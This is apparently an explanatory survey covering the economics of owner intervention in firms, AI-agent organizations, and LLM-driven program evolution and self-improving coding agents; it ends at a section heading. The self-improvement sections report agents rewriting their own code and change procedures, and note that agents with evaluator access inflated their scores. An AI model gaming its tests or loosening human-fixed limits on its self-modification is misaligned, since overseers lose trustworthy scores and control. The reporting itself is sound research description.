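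The hardest promise to keep is to intervene only for good reason. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, illustrated this with a changed version of the story of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. In the changed version, he also tells them to loosen the ropes if the ship is in danger, so when he shouts that he sees danger, they cannot know whether to believe him. Williamson's real example was General Motors, which bought the computer-services company EDS in 1984 and made an unusual effort to preserve EDS's incentives. Long disputes followed, partly because EDS disliked the transfer prices that General Motors proposed.

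Much of this argument assumes that the supplier's owner also ran it. If salaried managers were already in charge, the merger weakens incentives less. To explain why it would still do harm, Williamson had to point to office politics and bureaucracy. For example, managers of different divisions may do one another favours, and a firm that would drop an outside supplier at its first failure tends to give its own division another chance. These problems are plausible but hard to measure, and Williamson admitted that economists had studied them much less than market failures.

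### Why the owner can't stay out

Traditional contract theory could not explain the puzzle. In those models, the owner writes a contract and the manager responds to it, so an owner who bought a supplier could offer the old contract again. Crémer argues that in all the proposed solutions, which differ in what the owner does, the owner still acts after signing. In a 1986 model by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, whoever owns the machines can decide how to use them if later negotiations break down. This strengthens the owner's bargaining position and so changes how much each side is willing to invest beforehand. In Michael Riordan's 1990 model, the owner manipulates the accounts instead of paying a large reward.

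A kind and honest owner would not necessarily solve the problem, because the owner's better information can itself weaken a manager's incentives. In a model by Crémer, an able manager works hard partly because a bad result might make her look incompetent. After a merger, the owner can see that she is able, so he keeps her even if the result is bad. Keeping her is sensible at that point, but she expects it and so has less reason to work hard.

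Paul Milgrom and John Roberts emphasize the cost of lobbying inside firms. Suppose two divisions each spend $1 million of staff time trying to win the same $5 million budget. The firm loses $2 million whichever division wins. The owner could announce that he will ignore all lobbying, but some of the lobbyists will have information he needs. Once they have told him, ignoring it would be wasteful, so the divisions have good reason to keep lobbying.

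### Calculating without outside prices

Peter Klein, an economist in the Austrian tradition, gave a different explanation in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* (1996). Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that socialist planners could not compare ways of producing things, because without a market for machines and materials they would have no meaningful prices for them. Klein, following Murray Rothbard, applied this argument to firms. A carmaker with its own steelworks can compare the steelworks' costs with what other steelmakers charge. If the carmaker bought every steelmaker and every other user of steel, there would be no outside price for steel, and it could not easily tell whether the steelworks was wasting money.

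Klein's argument explains why one firm could not efficiently own everything, but it is a weaker explanation of why ordinary firms stop growing long before they take over a whole market. A very large firm could also estimate prices from its own data, so the argument is strongest where those estimates would depend on facts that only outside buyers and sellers would have revealed.

Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, adds that customers may not believe a promise of non-interference either. Molson Coors avoided advertising that it brewed Blue Moon, which it sold as a small-scale craft beer. Klein takes this as a sign that drinkers did not trust a big brewer to leave a small brand alone, though some may simply have disliked big brewers.

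### Oticon's internal market

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon tried something close to selective intervention in 1991. It abolished its departments and let employees propose projects and choose which ones to join, while a committee of managers kept the right to approve or stop projects. This arrangement became famous as the "spaghetti organization". Foss (2001), in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, found that managers kept interfering in decisions they had delegated. Employees lost motivation, and about a decade after the experiment began, Oticon had a more conventional structure.

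*Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* attributes the decline to the managers' inability to commit credibly to not intervening. The case fits Williamson's theory well, but Foss chose it to develop that theory, and one company can't show how common the problem is. Oticon also recovered financially and launched successful products under the new system, so the experiment was partly successful. The company's growth and its 1995 stock-market listing may have contributed to the return to a more ordinary structure.

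Foss (2006) himself has doubts about the theory in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*. He points out that most of Williamson's reasons concern the cost of merging, not of intervening. Neglected machines, for instance, are a problem even if the owner never gives an order. He also questions whether markets enforce promises better than firms do. Where courts are slow or corrupt, a firm may keep its word to its own divisions more reliably than strangers keep their contracts.

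Frequent intervention may even help. *More on Selective Intervention*, a later post by Foss, describes a study of 528 units in a European financial company. Units carried out head office's strategy better in parts of the company where people reported more frequent intervention. Foss and his colleagues suggest that staff learn what head office wants more easily from regular interventions than from rare ones. But the study measured how well units followed a strategy head office had already chosen. An organization looking for new ideas also needs units that will try things head office would not have chosen.

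### What a monopolist gains from a better product

Even a perfectly managed firm might innovate less if it had no rivals. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from the same invention because it already profits from what the invention replaces. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose a firm earns $60 million from its current product, and a better one would earn $100 million but end sales of the old one. The firm would gain $40 million, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million. If the new product cost $50 million to develop, only the newcomer would profit from developing it.

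The threat of entry can reverse the result. Suppose the two firms will compete if the newcomer develops the product first, and the old firm will then earn $20 million and the newcomer $50 million. If the old firm develops it first, it earns $100 million. It therefore has $80 million to gain from being first, compared with the newcomer's $50 million, so it now has the stronger incentive. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982. The argument does not apply to an organization that has already absorbed every possible rival, because no newcomer remains to threaten it.

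### When the number of firms makes no difference

A firm can also run many projects itself, so fewer firms need not mean fewer attempts. Sah and Stiglitz (1987), in *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms*, found conditions under which the total amount of research doesn't depend on how many firms there are. Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002), in *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, set out a version with these assumptions:

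- The firms sell identical products, have the same constant cost per unit, and compete on price. A firm therefore profits from an invention only if no other firm succeeds.
- Each firm can run as many projects as it likes. Every project either fails or lowers costs by the same amount, so a second success adds nothing to the first.
- Projects succeed or fail independently, whether the same firm runs them or different firms do.
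- One firm's success does not stop another from using its own discovery.

Let ρ be the chance that a project succeeds, π the profit from being the only firm to succeed, and m the cost of a project. With K projects in the whole industry, the last one is worthwhile if

ρ(1 − ρ)ᴷ⁻¹ π ≥ m.

The left-hand side is the prize times the chance that this project succeeds and all the others fail. The number of firms does not appear. With ρ at 0.2, π at $100 million and m at $5 million, a seventh project brings in $5.24 million on average and an eighth only $4.19 million. The industry therefore runs seven projects, whether two firms share them or seven firms run one each.

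The number of firms still affects customers. If two different firms succeed, competition pushes the price down to the new, lower cost, but a single firm with both successes can keep the price higher. The result also doesn't automatically extend from two firms to one. A monopolist usually charges more and sells less, so the same saving per unit is worth less to it, as Arrow's argument implies. The saving would be worth as much only if customers bought a fixed amount at any price the monopolist chose.

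The result does not hold under some other kinds of competition. In an example from Farrell and colleagues, firms choose how much to produce instead of competing on price. A firm can then profit from an invention even if a rival also succeeds, but each firm's sales shrink as more firms enter. The number of projects peaks at four firms, while the total benefit to firms and customers peaks at six. If firms agree to fix prices, the number of projects can rise or fall as firms join. Patents can lead a firm to pursue a second approach mainly to keep a rival from patenting it, which produces more variety than society needs. *A Note on the 'Invariance of Market Innovation'* (Iidaka, 2000) also disputes Sah and Stiglitz's claim that their strongest result holds in a wide range of situations.

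The most doubtful assumption in comparing a market with one organization is that projects are equally independent whoever runs them. Seven independent projects, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, have a 79 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Suppose instead that all seven depend on the same premise, which has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, each project has a 40 per cent chance of success, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each project still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 49 per cent.

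How an organization approves projects matters too. Farrell and colleagues consider a hierarchy in which every layer must approve a proposal. Suppose a fifth of proposals are good, and each reviewer approves 60 per cent of good ones and 40 per cent of bad ones. If three reviewers must all approve a project, 46 per cent of the approved projects are good, but 78 per cent of the good proposals are rejected. If any one of the three can approve it, as when an inventor can go from one investor to another, 94 per cent of good proposals are funded, along with 78 per cent of bad ones. Strict review is better when failures are expensive and good ideas are plentiful. One organization could use either rule, but both calculations hold only if the reviewers judge independently.

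### An organization made of AI agents

Several of these problems come from features of people that AI agents might not share. The table separates what each problem depends on.

| Problem | Self-interest | Hidden information | Broken promises | Shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected machines | The manager's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manipulated accounts and transfer prices | The owner's | Yes | Yes | No |
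| Weak rewards for innovation | The manager's | Partly | Yes | No |
| Internal lobbying | The divisions' | Yes | Yes | No |
| No outside prices | No | Yes, including facts nobody has | No | No |
| Replacement effect | The whole organization's | No | No | No |
| Every project rests on one judgment | No | No | No | Yes |

**Self-interest.** An AI agent running the lock workshop would not need to keep the profits in order to work hard. If it had the same goal as the carmaker, it would maintain the machines and report a cheaper process at once, whatever happened to the transfer price. But agents don't share a goal just because they have the same owner. If the carmaker trained or selected each agent by its own unit's reported profit, the workshop's agent would have the same reason as a human manager to skip maintenance. The replacement effect would also remain if the whole organization aimed at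 profit, but it would disappear if the organization also counted the benefit to customers.

**Hidden information.** AI agents can pass on complete records, so information need not be distorted as it moves between them, although a summary may still leave out something important. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025) that an AI firm could also copy its best workers and managers, and spread what each copy learns. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens Hayek's case for leaving decisions to people with local knowledge, because it can turn that knowledge into data and process much more of it in one place.

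They connect this to Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership. Suppose only one mechanic knows how to keep a workshop running. If someone else owns the workshop, she has less reason to develop her skill, because the owner can claim part of what it earns. This is a reason for her to own it. If an AI system can learn what she knows, her ownership matters less, and a large company could own many workshops without losing much. On this view, AI could centralize both decisions and ownership.

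Other economists had already disputed the idea that better computers could replace dispersed decisions. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde argued in 2020 that people change their behaviour, and may distort what they report, when they know a planner will use the data. In *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argued, like Hayek in his later work, that much of this knowledge does not exist until people compete. The objection about misreporting is weaker inside an organization whose agents share a goal, but it still applies to outside customers and suppliers. Boettke and Candela's objection is harder to avoid, except where the organization can run its own experiments.

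AI may also make markets cheaper to use. *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and colleagues, examines how AI agents could reduce the cost of finding trading partners, negotiating and writing contracts. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that a firm grows until handling one more transaction internally would cost as much as handling it through the market. If AI reduces both costs, firms could become larger or smaller, depending on which falls more.

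**Broken promises.** Software makes possible a kind of commitment that people can't make. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In a game where both players would normally cheat, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical and cheat otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither could do better by submitting a different one. Similarly, a carmaker could let a program set the transfer price and let the workshop's agent read the program's code.

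For this to work, the workshop's agent would have to know that the program it read is the one running, and that the carmaker can't replace it next year. This is Crémer's problem again, since an owner who can rewrite the code can still act after the contract is made. The program would also have to be simple enough to understand. A pricing rule of 20 lines is easy to check, but a language model contains billions of numbers, and reading them is not a reliable way to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

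Even permanent, readable code would not remove Odysseus's difficulty, because someone would still have to specify which circumstances justify an intervention, and a rule against all intervention would give up the benefit of having one owner. Code could enforce a simple promise, such as leaving a unit's budget alone for three years, more easily than a promise to intervene only when it helps. It could also let separate firms make binding promises to each other. Crémer mentions the reverse puzzle, in which two firms sign a contract to behave as if they had merged and so never need to merge. Better commitments would make both arrangements more feasible, so they do not clearly favour one large organization over many small ones.

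Having a common goal doesn't give agents different opinions about how to reach it. If three reviewers are copies that always reach the same verdict, requiring approval from all three, or from any one of them, gives the same result as asking a single reviewer. Experiments are needed to find out how similar the judgments of real AI copies are.

An organization could deliberately build agents that judge differently, but its centre would then have to let them act on judgments it thinks are wrong. Suppose a unit wants $10 million for a project that would be worth $100 million if it worked. The unit puts the chance of success at 40 per cent and expects to gain $30 million on average, while the centre puts it at 5 per cent and expects to lose $5 million. Both are honest and want the same thing, yet the centre has a good reason to cancel the project. In a market, the unit could look for another backer.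 In an organization, the centre could let the unit go ahead by writing code that stops the centre from interfering with units' budgets. But if the unit were a copy of the centre with the same evidence, it would also put the chance at 5 per cent and would not have asked for the money.

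## How do AI systems evolve programs and improve themselves?

Some AI systems already search for better computer programs. One or two language models write all the proposals, and a program tests them. As in a small research organization with a single owner, no outsider can back a proposal that has been rejected. Because these systems are partly computer programs themselves, some of them also search for better versions of themselves.

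### The common loop

Most of these systems repeat the same four steps:

1. A rule picks an earlier program from an archive to serve as the parent.
2. A language model reads the parent, often along with its score or a record of its failures, and writes a changed version.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. If the new program works at all, it goes into the archive, where it can become a parent in a later round.

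This is variation and selection, but the variation is guided. Random changes to the characters of a program would nearly always break it. A language model is trained on a great deal of code, so its changes usually make sense, and useful ones are far more common than they would be by chance. But it can't reliably predict which ones will work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own code. Every change was an attempted improvement, yet only 51.3 per cent of the new versions could still edit code. On Kronfeldner's scale of coupling, the loop therefore belongs well above zero and well below 100 per cent.

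### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, count FunSearch among the systems that established this loop. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in 2023 and used it on a problem that resembles the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour, and each feature comes in three versions. Three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A collection can have at most 20 cards without containing a set. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

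FunSearch searched for a short function that puts the cards in order, rather than searching through collections of cards directly. The researchers wrote the rest of the program, which goes through the cards in that order and keeps each one that does not complete a set. The language model wrote only the ordering function, and the evaluator counted the cards that the program kept.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a successor to FunSearch that combines the company's Gemini models with automatic evaluators. AlphaEvolve can change several parts of a much longer program, whereas FunSearch changed one short function. Its best-known discovery is a method for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly when they run AI models. The standard way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut for 2×2 matrices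 that reduces this to 49 when applied twice. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve's method needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

Saving one multiplication in 49 adds up for large matrices, because a programmer can split a matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, split each block again, and save at every level. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has six levels, so the number of multiplications falls by 1 − (48/49)⁶, or nearly 12 per cent. Real programs may gain less because they also spend time on additions and on moving data.

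AlphaEvolve also attempted more than 50 open problems in mathematics and, according to the *Lectures*, improved on the best known construction for about a fifth of them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists practical uses, including scheduling work in data centres and training language models more efficiently. It also notes that the main restriction is that a machine must be able to grade the answers.

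By late 2026, researchers were using similar methods to design software for quantum computers. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits and a separate program verified and scored them. On seven of eight tasks, the new circuits needed less memory and fewer of one particularly resource-intensive operation than the best known designs. On the eighth, the search found a new design that made a previously impractical method workable.

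Ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted quantum programs, so researchers cannot yet test larger ones by running them. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes using a proof checker to evaluate programs instead. Teams of AI agents wrote programs with proofs of what the programs did and how much computing they needed. The agents shared results through wikis and discussed ideas at organized conferences. Their programs improved on earlier baselines by a factor of up to 290 for quantum arithmetic and 11 for simulations relevant to fusion. A proof covers cases that nobody could test, but it shows only that a program meets its specification, which can still be wrong.

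### Replacing proof with testing

An early plan for self-improving AI also relied on proof. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would optimize itself deliberately, without any failed trials. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goal.

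Nobody can supply such proofs for a modern AI agent. Zhang and colleagues note that the effect of even a seemingly useful change, such as giving a coding agent a tool for running tests, depends on the language model's training and on the task. A tool designed for one setting may confuse an agent in another. Their Darwin Gödel Machine therefore makes the change and tests the result.

The main run began with one simple coding agent, which consisted of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and code that let it run commands and edit files. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the system could change only the code around it. In each round, another language model read the record of a task that the parent agent had failed and suggested one general improvement. The parent then wrote it into a copy of its own code.

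The score was the share of tasks that the new agent solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from public software projects. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. To save money, the researchers first gave each new agent ten tasks, and only agents that could still edit code went on to 50 more. The strongest agents then attempted another 140.

### How the system picks parents

An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score, α, and on how many of its children can still edit code, n. Its weight is

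w = [1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + n)],

and its chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total for all the agents in the archive that do not already have a perfect score. The expression in the first pair of brackets rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50 per cent. The other falls as the agent has more working children. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of being picked |
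|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 26% |
| Newcomer | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 70% |
| Original | 20% | 2 | 0.016 | 4% |

The newcomer is not the best agent, but it is the most likely parent because it has no children yet. Once it also has four working children, its weight drops to 0.054 and the best agent becomes more likely to be chosen. The original agent always has some chance of being chosen, so the search can return to it if all the later agents turn out to be dead ends.

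### Two dips on the way to 50 per cent

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. Its new code let it view and edit part of a file instead of the whole file, attempt a task several times, and use a language model to choose the best attempt. A separate run on Polyglot, another set of programming tasks, raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

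Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one ingredient missing. Their Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement: the original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

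Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change could spoil everything built on it. Removing the archive lowered SWE-bench performance by 27 percentage points. Always building on the best agent recovered almost 17 of those points, and also building on other agents recovered the other 10. Much of the archive's value therefore seems to come from being able to return to earlier agents.

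The winning agent's ancestry shows how this can help. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A rule that always picked the best agent would not have built on either of them, but the archive kept them because they could still edit code. The route from 111 to 100 in the landscape of eight designs also passes through a worse design.

When the original agent made every change, only 32.5 per cent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3 per cent in the full system. The improved agents were therefore better at making changes as well as at solving tasks.

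These comparisons are imprecise because the SWE-bench scores come from single runs on at most 200 tasks, so chance alone could easily move a score by three or four points. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that its score on that benchmark is fairly consistent. The full run also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the version without self-improvement.

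Some of the improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. But when the researchers ran the agent evolved for Polyglot with two other models, it scored only just over one point higher than the original agent did with the same models. Some of the improvements were evidently specific to the model used in the search.

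### Editing the procedure for making changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at improving itself because its task, fixing software, resembled changing its own code. An agent that gets better at fixing software will probably also get better at editing itself, but one that gets better at writing poetry may not. The researchers wrote the instructions for suggesting improvements, and the system could not edit them.

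*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the code that does the task and the code that makes changes in one editable program, so it can rewrite how it changes itself. Its starting instruction was simply to modify any part of the code.

On Polyglot, this approach did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The more interesting tests were outside programming. In one, the agent read research papers and predicted whether conferences had accepted them. In another, it wrote the reward rule for training a simulated four-legged robot to move. The agents practised on walking, but their final test was getting the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the final tests from five runs of 100 rounds each.

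| Version | Paper review | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| No self-improvement: original procedure makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the difference. The original agent scored 0.0 because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the early improvement was learning that format. A program that guessed in the right format would have scored much better than the original agent. The robot results are more informative because the original agent already scored 0.060. Hyperagents nearly always found rules that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system often got stuck at a local optimum, with rules that made the robot stand tall. However, Hyperagents'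 lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant on either task.

The system also changed how it searched. It added code to track scores across rounds and created a memory to store its conclusions. In one entry, it recorded that the agent from round 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that the one from round 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine their strengths. With notes like these, earlier results can influence which variants appear next, so variation becomes more guided over time.

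To test whether the new procedures were useful elsewhere, the researchers applied them to a task the system had not seen, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They kept the procedure for making changes fixed and measured how much it improved the grader in 50 rounds.

| What they transferred | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| The code that does the task | 0.100 |
| The code that makes changes | 0.620 |
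| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the procedure for making changes, which is good evidence that the system had learned something general about improving programs. But the original grader had the same formatting problem, so some of this gain again came from fixing it. The head start also mostly disappeared with time. When the system could keep editing its procedure for 200 rounds, it reached 0.640 with the transferred agents and 0.610 from scratch, a difference that could easily be chance. *Hyperagents* therefore does not claim to show that self-improvement speeds up without limit.

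### Comparing lineages

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each change responds to one agent's failure on one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also base changes on comparisons, either between one agent's attempts at different tasks or between attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages. If an agent fails a task that another lineage solved, it studies the successful attempt and adapts the useful part to its own code.

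Comparisons can help locate a fault. Suppose an agent fails a task that relies on ten parts of its code, one of which is faulty. An editor who picks a part at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the fault. If the agent failed another task for the same reason, and the two tasks share only three of those parts, the chance rises to one in three. But if the failures had different causes, the comparison would mislead the editor. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help if the evidence from them is sound. Their simulations build in this advantage, so only experiments can show how large it is in practice.

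The main experiment raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent without changing the model. The evolved code reached 96.9 per cent with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) removed test scores from the search. It ran two lineages of agents and told one to look for missing abilities and the other to look for better ways to respond when something goes wrong. In each generation, both agents read the records of both lineages' latest edits, then changed their own code and checked that it ran. The new versions made the next changes, whether or not they were better at anything else. Ideas spread between the lineages. For example, a tool for replacing an exact piece of text appeared in one lineage in the first generation and in the other in the second.

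After ten generations, the two agents' average score had risen in all six combinations of models and benchmarks, although one agent got worse on one benchmark. With DeepSeek's models, the search cost $4.03, about half as much as two alternatives that used test scores. The benefit of sharing records is less certain, because the differences on SWE-bench were small and came from only 120 tasks. With DeepSeek's models, the agents averaged 86.7 per cent with the records and 83.8 per cent without them. With OpenAI's models, they averaged 76.2 per cent with the records and 74.2 per cent without them.

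Yang and colleagues adapted their starting agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine's published code. Using a DeepSeek model from 2026, the agent solved 81.7 per cent of their SWE-bench tasks before any self-improvement. Their sample of tasks differed from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but newer language models have probably raised scores more than 80 rounds of changes to the surrounding code did in 2025.

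### Who sets the goal and the test

Schmidhuber's original plan did not need an archive of imperfect agents. Researchers who built working systems added variation and selection back to deliberate self-improvement because neither they nor their language models could reliably predict which changes would help. SelfSearch moves furthest away from this approach, since no score decides which agent survives. Its agents still test their edits and repair the ones that fail, so much of the selection happens within each agent, whose checks act as vicarious selectors.

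People kept control of a good deal in all these systems.

| System | What the system could change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One function | The rest of the program and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language models, tasks, scoring, choice of parents, and instructions for suggesting improvements |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | The agent's code, including its procedure for making changes | Language model, tasks, scoring, choice of parents, and number of rounds |
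| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model, tasks, scoring, and rules for choosing parents and comparisons |
| SelfSearch | The agent's code | Language models, the program that runs the agent, spending limits, search directions, and final tests |

Some of these limits may be temporary. *Hyperagents* includes preliminary experiments in which the system could also edit how it chose parents. The reason to protect the test is stronger, because an agent that can read the test cases may write a program that fits them but does worse on new ones. Ai and colleagues found that giving agents access to the evaluator inflated the agents' scores, so their system keeps the evaluator private and blocks attempts to read it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that suggested improvements could see SWE-bench's private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found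 no sign that the agents had memorized the answers, but such inspection gets harder as the code grows.

Ai and colleagues also found that scores fell and costs rose when the agent that writes programs directed the whole search. They argue that an unchecked lesson from one attempt can enter the agents' shared memory and narrow the search too soon. March's simulated organization had a similar problem when everyone adopted the official beliefs too quickly.

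Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a self-improving program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb but had no automatic test it could rely on. Ren and colleagues note that it depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. Automatic evaluators now do most of that work, but people still decide what the evaluators measure.

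## Does evolutionary search beat simpler search at equal cost?

AlphaEvolve's records show that the whole system can find good programs, but not that evolution was necessary. Its language models might have done as well with independent sampling, a simpler method in which researchers ask the same question thousands of times and keep the best answer. The samples are independent only in the sense that none builds on another, since they all come from the same models.

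A fair test gives both methods the same model, problem description, evaluator and computing budget. Each of these can change which method wins.

### Nine problems at $20 each

The problem description given to a search method can by itself make the method look better. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on a circle-packing problem in which a program must fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three runs with a bare description of the problem. The same hints made two simpler methods do slightly worse, perhaps because those methods make different mistakes.

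Gideoni and colleagues then gave every method a bare description and $20 worth of Google's Gemini 2.5 models for each of nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had attempted. They compared ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling and with what they call sequential sampling, in which they prompt the model for 20 programs, pick three at random from those that ran, and include them with their scores in the prompt for 20 more. After ten rounds they start again from nothing.

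| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 problems | 2 problems | 5 problems |
| Sequential sampling | 4 problems | 2 problems | 3 problems |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and lost on five. Sequential sampling, which chose at random which earlier programs to build on, matched or beat it on six. These results are therefore better evidence against elaborate rules for choosing which programs to build on than against building on earlier programs at all. Both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, where each method could write 50 programs.

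A weakness of the mathematical comparison is that the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show how misleading single runs can be. They ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on several tasks, including Cloudcast, where the goal is to find a cheap way to send data to many cloud data centres. On Cloudcast, one system, EvoX, had the lowest average score for a single run but the highest when they kept the best of 40 runs.

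### The price of a proposal

Evolutionary search usually costs more per program tried. Language models read and write text in tokens, typically a few characters long, and companies charge by the token. The prompt for a fresh sample only has to describe the problem, while an evolutionary prompt also includes the program to be changed and often some earlier ones. These programs tend to get longer during a run.

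In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved and colleagues counted the tokens used in 600 runs, 40 for each combination of three evolutionary systems and five tasks. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. On average, a proposal used about six times as many tokens as a sample. Thirty million tokens are enough for roughly 1,100 proposals or 6,000 samples.

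The main runs used GPT-5 mini, and later runs used two other language models on some of the tasks. The table shows evolution's lead over sampling when both used the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | not tested |
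| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | not tested | 53% to 59% |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2% to 4% | not tested | 15% to 25% |
| Scheduling requests to language models | about 0% | not tested | 6% to 15% |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat sampling by no more than 5 per cent in 12 of the 15 comparisons, and in one of those 12 it did very slightly worse. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23 to 28 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained much more from evolution on tasks where GPT-5 mini had gained little, so the value of evolution depends on the model as well as the task.

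Matching the methods by tokens changed the results less than the sixfold difference in price might suggest. With GPT-5 mini, evolution's average lead was about 9 per cent when both methods wrote the same number of programs and 7 per cent when they used the same number of tokens. Matching tokens let sampling write more programs, but these added little because its scores had levelled off. The last doubling of the sample count raised the best score by 3.6 per cent on Cloudcast, 1.4 per cent on the Heilbronn problem, and less than half a per cent on the other tasks. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so Oved and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds on its lead.

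A lead of 4 per cent is large on the circle-packing problem, where AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586, an improvement of less than 0.1 per cent.

### Why the Heilbronn problem rewards improvement

Gideoni and colleagues used a version of the Heilbronn problem in which a program must place 11 points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The points form 165 triangles, and moving one point changes 45 of them. One badly placed point can ruin the score, but a program can keep raising it by enlarging whichever triangle is currently the smallest. Oved and colleagues conclude from the scores that editing a good program keeps producing gains on this task, while on the others sampling a new program works almost as well, but they did not test this separately.

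This kind of accumulation saves compute only when there are enough choices to get right. Suppose a good program depends on n choices, and the model gets each one right half the time. Independent sampling needs 2ⁿ samples on average to get them all right at once. A search that works on one choice at a time and keeps each success needs about 2n proposals. If each proposal takes as much compute as six samples, the search takes as much as 12n samples, which is less than independent sampling needs only when n is at least 7.

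| Choices to get right | Cost of independent sampling | Cost of step-by-step search, in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 36 |
| 6 | 64 | 72 |
| 7 | 128 | 84 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 120 |

Sampling takes less compute for up to six choices, and step-by-step search takes less beyond that. The crossover also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model gets each choice right 90 per cent of the time, it needs only about three samples to get ten choices right. The calculation assumes that the score rises with every correct choice, which is not true where a search can get stuck at a local optimum.

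### Selecting for a faulty test

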